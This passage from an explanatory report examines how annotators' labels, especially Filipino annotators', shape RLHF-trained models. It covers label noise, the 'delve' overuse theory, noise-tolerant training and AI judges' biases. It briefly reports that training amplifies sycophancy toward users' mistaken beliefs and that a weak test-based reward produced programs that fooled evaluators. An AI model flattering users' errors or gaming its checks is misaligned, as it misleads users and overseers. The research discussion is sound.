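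The survey also casts some doubt on the zones in the later reanalysis. Saakyan and colleagues used a system that puts the Philippines in the "Latin America" zone, because its zones reflect values and history as well as geography. This groups the survey's Filipinos with its Brazilians, although the Filipino ranking was closer to those of India and the United States. The 3.3% in the earlier table may therefore understate how much the eight countries differed.

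### Tests and hate speech data in Filipino

Kalahi tests whether chatbots' answers in Filipino suit Filipino culture, and SEA-SafeguardBench tests safety in Southeast Asian languages, including Filipino. Such tests can reveal that a model handles Filipino badly, but they don't measure whether Filipino annotators judge differently from others. Even if Filipinos agree closely about the right answers, people elsewhere might choose the same ones. To find out, a researcher would have to give the same items to annotators abroad. Hate speech datasets labelled only by Filipinos have the same limitation.

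*Pluralis v0.1* (2026) improves on earlier tests by having raters from several Asian countries judge an answer's safety and its cultural appropriateness separately. A reply that leaves out the Tagalog politeness word "po" could then be rated safe but inappropriate, and annotators could agree on its safety while disagreeing on its appropriateness. But some of the groups are very small. The 12 raters in India included only four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. In a group of four, one rater's change of mind moves the result by 25 percentage points, and it is hard to tell whether a rating reflects a view common among Tamil speakers or only that person's.

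A developer without Filipino annotators may not be able to rely on a model to imitate them. Saakyan and colleagues asked four small models to predict how each group of countries in their study would judge an item. On the D3CODE comments, the models did not consistently beat a rule that called everything unsafe. Stronger models may do better, but a developer would still need real Filipino labels to check their predictions.

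### One's own opinion or a guess at the client's

Most of these studies asked people what they personally thought, whereas paid annotators usually have to apply a client's rules. When a Filipino annotator marks an English reply as inoffensive under an American company's guidelines, the label could mean "I don't mind this" or "I don't think they would mind this".

Filipino and American annotators can produce the same labels even when they judge differently, so a company that sees only the labels would miss the difference. Suppose 60% of Filipino annotators and 30% of American ones find a reply rude. If half of the Filipinos who find it rude mark it acceptable because they assume the client won't mind, 30% of each group will mark it rude.

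Guessing what other people would think can also make two groups appear to disagree when they don't. An annotator who has heard that Americans disapprove of jokes about accents might mark a harmless one as offensive, even though neither the annotator nor most Americans would mind it.

D3CODE, by Davani and colleagues, offers some evidence of how much instructions change people's judgments. Half the participants got a definition of extremely offensive language, and half used their own. Regional differences were smaller among people with the definition, but they did not disappear. The definition was one sentence long, and nobody's pay depended on following it. An annotator with 20 pages of rules and regular test questions would probably move further towards the client's view.

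Annotators from the client's own country also have to guess what the client wants. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues also had a group of Americans rate 350 conversations, and compared their majority verdicts with those of Google's in-house safety experts. The verdicts differed on 34% of the conversations, and in nearly all of these the expert called the conversation unsafe while the majority called it safe. An American annotator who relied on personal judgment would have often disagreed with the company's experts. A Filipino annotator has to work out the same company policy, and may also have to work out what an American reference or insult means.

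Annotators may not admit when they don't understand a comment. In D3CODE, they could choose "I do not understand this message". Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. The comments were probably not easier to understand in countries where fewer people speak English at home. Native speakers may have been more likely to notice that they were missing context, or other annotators may have been more reluctant to say they didn't understand. If reluctance explains the difference, annotators who could lose work for skipping an item would have even more reason to guess.

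Some of the annotators' own views may still reach the finished data. Davani and colleagues compared people's ratings with scores from Perspective API, a Google tool that detects toxic comments. The tool's scores matched majority ratings more closely in Latin America and the Arab countries than in North America. The researchers suggest that this may be because the industry hires so many annotators in poorer countries. But the same pattern could arise because the tool tends to give high scores and people in Latin America and the Arab countries gave the highest ratings.

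On a paid project, annotators probably guess at the client's view when they realise it may differ from their own, and otherwise rely on personal judgment. Most people know that opinions on religion or the drug war vary, so they can set their own aside. They are less likely to notice that they find one phrase more natural than another. If this is right, a client's rules would hide differences over religion better than differences in English. Nobody seems to have tested this with Filipino annotators, but a company could easily do so by asking them for both their own answer to each item and the one they think the client would give, much as researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers for their own opinion and the average American's.

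### Do annotators' dialects explain "delve"?

Chatbots use some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", far more than people do. Some commentators suggest this reflects the English of the annotators who chose between the chatbots' answers. The best-known version concerns annotators in Africa, but the theory could apply equally well to those in the Philippines.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after, by having both continue almost 10,000 summaries of medical papers. The fine-tuned version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the original. Its use of "underscore" was also higher, at 125 times per million words compared with about 4. Fine-tuning included more than people's preferences, so this comparison alone can't show that annotators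 caused the increases.

The researchers then tested whether people prefer such words. They had Llama write hundreds of versions of the same scientific summaries and chose 30 pairs of similar length. One text in each pair had many of the words that fine-tuning had made more common, and the other had few. They recruited 400 people in poorer countries where English is widely used, and paid them an average of $15 an hour to pick the text they preferred. After removing nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, the researchers had 4,039 choices. Participants chose the text with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

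That slight preference gives a score gap of about 0.10 in the Bradley-Terry formula, compared with 0.94 for the ice question. A reward model trained on very many labels could still learn the preference.

The result is also less certain than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20. Their second analysis allows for this, but it tests whether the share differs from zero, when it should test for a difference from 50%, which would mean no preference. The figures they report imply a margin of error of about three points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from roughly 49% to 55%, a range that includes 50%.

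Even if the preference is real, we can learn almost nothing about Filipinos from it. About 90% of the people recruited were in Africa. The other 10%, about 40 people before exclusions, were in Southeast Asia, and people in Indonesia and Malaysia were eligible as well as those in the Philippines. The study had no comparison group of Americans or Britons, so they might have made the same choices. The researchers had also removed texts containing the most notorious chatbot words, such as "realm", because many readers now dislike them. Participants chose texts containing "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because they had begun to recognise that word too.

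Juzek and Ward don't claim that dialect is the cause, and they note that follow-up work has not confirmed the idea. They point out that annotators tend to be young and that most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. Annotators skimming an unfamiliar text may also treat an impressive word as a sign of quality. That would be a shortcut like choosing the longer answer, and hurried annotators could take it whether they were American or Filipino.

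To test the dialect theory on Filipinos, researchers would need to give the same pairs to annotators in Manila and the United States, with the same pay and time limits. They could also check whether the overused words were more common in Philippine than in American writing before ChatGPT's release in 2022. If the words weren't more common, Philippine English would be an unlikely source of them, whatever Filipino annotators preferred.

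## How much do flawed labels change the trained model?

In Juzek and Ward's experiment, people chose the text with more words typical of chatbots only 52.4% of the time. Training could erase a preference that slight or make it one of a model's most obvious traits. Which happens depends on whether annotators' choices lean in one direction and how hard the developer trains the model to get high scores.

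### Random and systematic error in numbers

Suppose 80% of people truly prefer answer A to answer B, but annotators record the wrong choice 20% of the time. The share of labels for A is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. Random flips pull the share towards 50%, but can't reverse the order unless they affect more than half the labels.

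A company can compensate for flawed labels by buying more of them. It needs nearly four times as many as it would with perfect labels to be equally sure that A is ahead.

Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, but 30% of annotators always pick the longer one to save time. Only 42% of labels (0.7 × 0.6) favour the shorter answer, so the longer one scores 0.32 higher. Buying more labels from the same workforce would not help. These annotators would reverse any majority preference for the shorter answer held by fewer than about 71% of people. If 80% of people preferred the shorter answer, it would still receive 56% of the labels.

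### Why training can enlarge a lean

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what training against a reward model would produce if it worked perfectly:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. The table applies the formula to the two examples, assuming the language model starts out writing each kind of answer half the time.

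| Share of answers after training | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no label errors | 80% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| A, a fifth of labels flipped | 68% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Longer answer, no label errors | 40% | 16% | 2% |
| Longer answer, 30% of annotators always pick it | 58% | 78% | 96% |

When β is 1, the model reproduces the proportions in the labels. Raising β makes the random errors almost irrelevant, because A has the higher score with or without them. The same increase turns a 58% lean towards long answers in the labels into a model that gives long answers 96% of the time, and Juzek and Ward's 52.4% would become 72%. Real training is messier, because a reward model has to generalise from limited labels and developers may keep β low.

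Shapira and colleagues apply the analysis to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that training makes a model more sycophantic when answers that agree with the user tend to get higher scores. If a model almost never agrees with a particular false belief, training has little agreement to amplify.

The effect on the model depends on how strongly annotators prefer one kind of answer, as well as how often. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons, they have a 60% chance of choosing the agreeing answer. In the tenth, that answer endorses something absurd, and the chance is only 1%. The agreeing answer then scores about 0.09 lower on average, and light training would make the model slightly less sycophantic.

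The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then used a reward model to select the best of several answers. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the others.

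This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies a bias, but the experiment did not trace the bias to annotators. A reward model may also favour a wrong answer because it can't identify the right one. However, Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness.

They suspect the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because someone with a misconception will reward answers that share it. If so, an annotator in Manila who judges answers to strangers' prompts might reward sycophancy less than users who rate their own conversations. This is a conjecture, though, and an annotator might also reward agreement because it seems kinder.

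*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the same idea of amplification and proposes an audit for biases that come from the rater's state. By the arithmetic above, fatigue would do the most damage if it pushed annotators towards the same kind of answer.

### Experiments that corrupt the labels

Several researchers have deliberately flipped preference labels and measured the effect on the trained model. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, using a language model of 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They treated a larger model's preferences as correct, so they knew how many labels were wrong. They varied the error rate from 5% to 50%, on summaries and dialogue, and counted how often the trained model's answers beat its answers from before training.

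When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, a ten-point increase in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, and made it worse only when the labels were random.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used newer but still small models, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 1.7B. The researchers flipped none, 20% or 40% of the labels in existing preference datasets, then trained reward models on them. Each reward model picked the best of 20 answers, and GPT-5 judged whether its pick beat the language model's default answer. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for a noise-tolerant method that the researchers propose.

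| Win rate (Wang and colleagues) | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dialogue | 80.0% / 81.4% | 78.3% / 78.9% | 69.7% / 72.6% |
| Llama, summaries | 79.4% / 82.8% | 76.4% / 83.2% | 69.1% / 77.5% |
| Qwen, dialogue | 63.4% / 67.6% | 55.5% / 61.8% | 43.9% / 58.2% |
| Qwen, summaries | 81.3% / 81.5% | 76.2% / 80.0% | 63.3% / 71.6% |

With ordinary training, flipping 20% of the labels lowered Llama's results by only two or three points. Qwen's results fell more, and with 40% flipped, its picks in dialogue were worse than the default answer. The true error rates were higher than the column headings indicate, because the original labels already contained mistakes. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% brings the total to 35%, and flipping 40% brings it to 45%.

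Skipping the reward model does not avoid the problem. When Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the language models directly on the labels, flipping 40% of labels lowered the win rate by 16 to 19 points. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) also reports a marked decline when DPO is used for safety training. Its most robust method used a separate reward model that had not been trained on the corrupted labels. That approach would help a company only if the separate model's annotators had not made the same mistakes.

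In these experiments, Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error: random flips, mistakes concentrated on close pairs, and slightly wrong scores. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm. But none of them favoured a particular kind of answer, so the results don't show that only the error rate matters.

The best evidence on errors that consistently favour one kind of answer is still anecdotal. OpenAI's early summariser learned to copy whole sentences, and InstructGPT learned to hedge, apparently because annotators or their instructions favoured both. A researcher could easily test the effect properly by taking an existing dataset, changing a random 30% of the labels to favour the longer answer, and training a model on the result.

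### Methods that tolerate noise

In ordinary training, the labels that contradict the reward model most strongly have the most influence on it. Many of those labels are mistakes, so the reward model may end up learning them. Wang and colleagues replace the usual penalty with

penalty = −log[(exp(d) + a) / (exp(d) + 1)]

Here d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and a is η/(1 − η), where η is the error rate the developer assumes. If η is zero, this is the ordinary penalty. If η is above zero, a label that badly contradicts the reward model has hardly any influence.

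This works well on random error. If 68% of labels favour A and the developer assumes that a fifth are wrong, the method recovers the original 80% and the gap of 1.39. But it makes the same correction when the errors mostly favour one answer. In the ice example, 72% of annotators choose the answer about air bubbles. With the same assumption, the method in effect treats the annotators who knew the science as careless, inferring that about 87% really prefer the air bubble answer and doubling the gap from 0.94 to 1.87.

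The method also assumes that one answer in every pair is truly better. Wang and colleagues show that a developer can safely overestimate the error rate under that assumption. But where people sincerely disagree, an overestimate makes the method treat the majority's choice as unanimous. If the developer assumed a 30% error rate in the ice example, the method would dismiss the 28% who chose the correct answer.

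*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate chance of error for each item, which makes sense because annotators make more mistakes on hard items. The estimates are guaranteed to converge quickly when the developer starts with an accurate reward model, but flawed labels make such a model difficult to obtain. Gao and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, discarding labels in which a model had little confidence, but it helped only with certain kinds of noise. A stronger penalty for departing from the starting model generally did not help.

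### Keeping disagreement

A developer who wants to preserve minority views can start by keeping every annotator's label instead of only the majority's choice. Suppose three of five annotators prefer a reply in Filipino without "po" and two prefer the version with it. If the developer trains on all five labels, the gap between the two replies' scores is 0.41. If it trains only on the majority's choice, no label favors the other reply, so training keeps widening the gap.

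Even when all five labels are kept, the result is a single score that doesn't record who disagreed or how strongly. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example in which four men and four women rated the offensiveness of an online comment on a five-point scale. The two groups had the same average, although the men all chose the second or third point, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the third point and one found it very offensive.

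Occhipinti and colleagues therefore compare the whole spread of ratings. They measure the difference between two spreads by how many ratings would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one into the other. They use this measure to grade AI judges. A developer could in principle also train a model to match a group's spread of ratings instead of its average.

This would cost more, because the company needs several labels for each item and a record of who gave each one, but it may not need to know much about the annotators' backgrounds. Occhipinti and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which people's past labels or stated values predicted their judgments better than demographic categories did. A company that wanted its model to reflect Filipino annotators' views might therefore learn more from each person's earlier answers than from their nationality.

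### Dialects and opinions after fine-tuning

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared open models before and after the steps that turn them into chatbots. In one test, the models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which a player gives hints about it. Before fine-tuning, they did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian players, guessing roughly 5% or 8% of the words correctly depending on the model. When fine-tuning changed accuracy much, it raised it for all three groups, but most for Americans. In one model, the first stage raised accuracy by 29 points for Americans, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. The gap between dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%.

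In the study, most of the gap appeared when the models learned from example answers, before they were trained on preference labels. This suggests that annotators' preferences were not the main cause. Three of the four finished chatbots were then trained on preferences from GPT-4, not people.

The fourth, Meta's Llama 2 Chat, did use human preferences. Ryan and colleagues compared its answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before fine-tuning, the model was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, and afterwards it was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. It also moved towards the United States relative to China and Jordan, but not significantly relative to Germany or Australia. Meta did not release the version between the two stages of fine-tuning, so outsiders can't tell how much of this shift came from preference labels. The chatbots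 trained on GPT-4's preferences shifted in similar ways. Neither test included the Philippines.

Ryan and colleagues also found a case where a chatbot did not adopt its reward model's preferences. The reward model for Starling, an open chatbot, ranked countries much as Americans do in opinion polls, but Starling's own rankings stayed close to those of the model it was built on. The researchers infer that if questions about countries don't come up in training, the reward model can't change the answers. Annotators' preferences on a subject may therefore have little effect unless the developer's training prompts cover it.

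Reward models also have biases that don't come from annotators. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference labels. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variations of "freedom" highest. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, they needed roughly 100,000 or more preference pairs to reduce the difference between those built on Gemma and those built on Llama. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

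It is risky to draw conclusions about the people who labelled a chatbot's training data from the chatbot's values. Some of a model's existing leanings also take many labels to shift, which limits the influence of both good and bad annotators.

### Feedback from rules, tests and other models

Flawed human labels would matter much less if developers had largely stopped using them. In December 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model, rather than a person, picks the less harmful answer based on written principles. Google researchers later compared this kind of training, known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with training on human feedback for summaries and dialogue.

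Gao and colleagues list published error rates in which AI feedback was no worse than some human labels. The rates were measured against references such as experts' preferences. On one widely used set of chatbot questions, 19–37% of human labels and 15–34% of AI labels were wrong. Models have improved greatly since then, though they may still share a mistake that no expert has noticed.

Developers often don't need people or an AI judge for mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answer or run tests on the code. This removes annotators' errors, but developers can still reward the wrong thing. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a reward based on two simple tests led to programs that fooled evaluators more often.

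*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a system that combines these approaches. Programs check the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the developers prepared rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer should contain, and the language model itself grades answers against them. This replaces the conventional reward model and, according to DeepSeek, needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", which could mean a few hundred labels or many thousands.

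Anthropic still pays workers from data platforms to help improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make a model misbehave), according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay, and that its contracts set standards for workers' wellbeing. The short section on these workers doesn't name the platforms or countries or give the number of people involved.

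A bad preference label can teach the model something wrong, while a careless safety evaluation or a half-hearted attempt to break the model is more likely to leave a fault undiscovered. The noise experiments and formulas above don't measure the risk of missed faults.

Developers seem able to get by with fewer human labels for each model, and vendors' move towards specialists suggests that developers are choosier about whose labels they buy. These documents do not support the stronger claim that human labels now matter little across the industry. OpenAI's contractors were still reading users' prompts in 2026, according to the leaked documents on Project Lily.

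When there are fewer labels, each one can also have more influence. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for judging research reports. Part of the model's reward depends on whether the rubric gives a higher score to the report that human annotators preferred. If those annotators had no time to check the facts and chose the longer report, the model could earn that part of the reward by adding a criterion such as "covers the topic in depth". An engineer who read the rubric would probably find this criterion reasonable, and the annotators' shortcut would then affect every report the system graded.

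### Whose judgments AI judges reproduce

AI feedback often replaces many annotators with a single model, so any bias in that model affects all the labels. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on 30 pairs of texts that differed in formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five chose the formatted version nearly every time, far more often than two human annotators did. Two people and 30 pairs are too few to measure the gap precisely. The judges' preference may still come from humans, since Lambert lists a liking for certain formatting among the biases in preference data.

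Occhipinti and colleagues had 23 open models judge politeness, intimacy and offensiveness without telling them whose view to take, then compared the results with human ratings. Overall, the models came closest to White and college-educated annotators. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) similarly found that, on legal questions about what counts as reasonable, models answered more like older, White, male and more educated people. That pattern emerged across all the questions together but was seldom strong on any single one.

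Preference labels are probably not the main reason models match White annotators better than Black ones. In Occhipinti and colleagues' study, the average gap was larger in models that had not yet been fine-tuned (0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1) than after fine-tuning (0.047). The models probably picked up much of this bias from the text they were first trained on.

When the researchers gave the fine-tuned judge models a demographic profile to imitate, the models' judgments moved closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups. The study did not separate Filipinos from other Asian annotators, but like Saakyan and colleagues' results, it is a reason to doubt that a model can replace Filipino annotators.

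Developers often include a few human-labelled examples in a judge's prompt, and these labels can also influence its decisions. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples that were mostly acceptances raised a judge's acceptance rate to 20–30 points above the human consensus. Examples skewed equally towards rejection had no such effect. If this holds elsewhere, a few labels from lenient annotators could make a judge far too lenient, while labels from strict ones might change little. The judge also agreed with people much less than the human annotators agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.17 to 0.36 compared with 0.69.

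Developers commonly test AI judges by how often they agree with people, which gives human bias another way to persist. If hurried annotators supplied the test labels and favoured long answers, a judge that also favoured long answers would score higher than one that checked the facts.

### What developers don't publish

Nobody outside the companies can say how much of a current model's behaviour comes from labels made in the Philippines. OpenAI published its survey of contractors' nationalities for InstructGPT, but Ryan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most human preference datasets since then lacked this information. Bommasani et al. (2025) found in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that most or all of the developers they assessed were still secretive about data labour. This has probably not improved much, since companies' average score for overall transparency fell significantly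 in the following year's index, to 40 out of 100 (Stanford, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, 2025).

To estimate how much flawed labels changed a model, an outsider would need to know how the Filipino annotators' labels were used, not just how many annotators there were. An error has a different effect depending on whether the label was used to train a reward model, help write a rubric, test an AI judge or check the finished chatbot. It would also help to know how many people labelled each item and how the vendor paid them.

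The companies could investigate this privately. A developer that knows which vendor supplied each label could retrain the reward model without one vendor's labels and see which answers' scores change. If long or confident answers scored lower, that would suggest the vendor's annotators had been favoring such answers as a shortcut.
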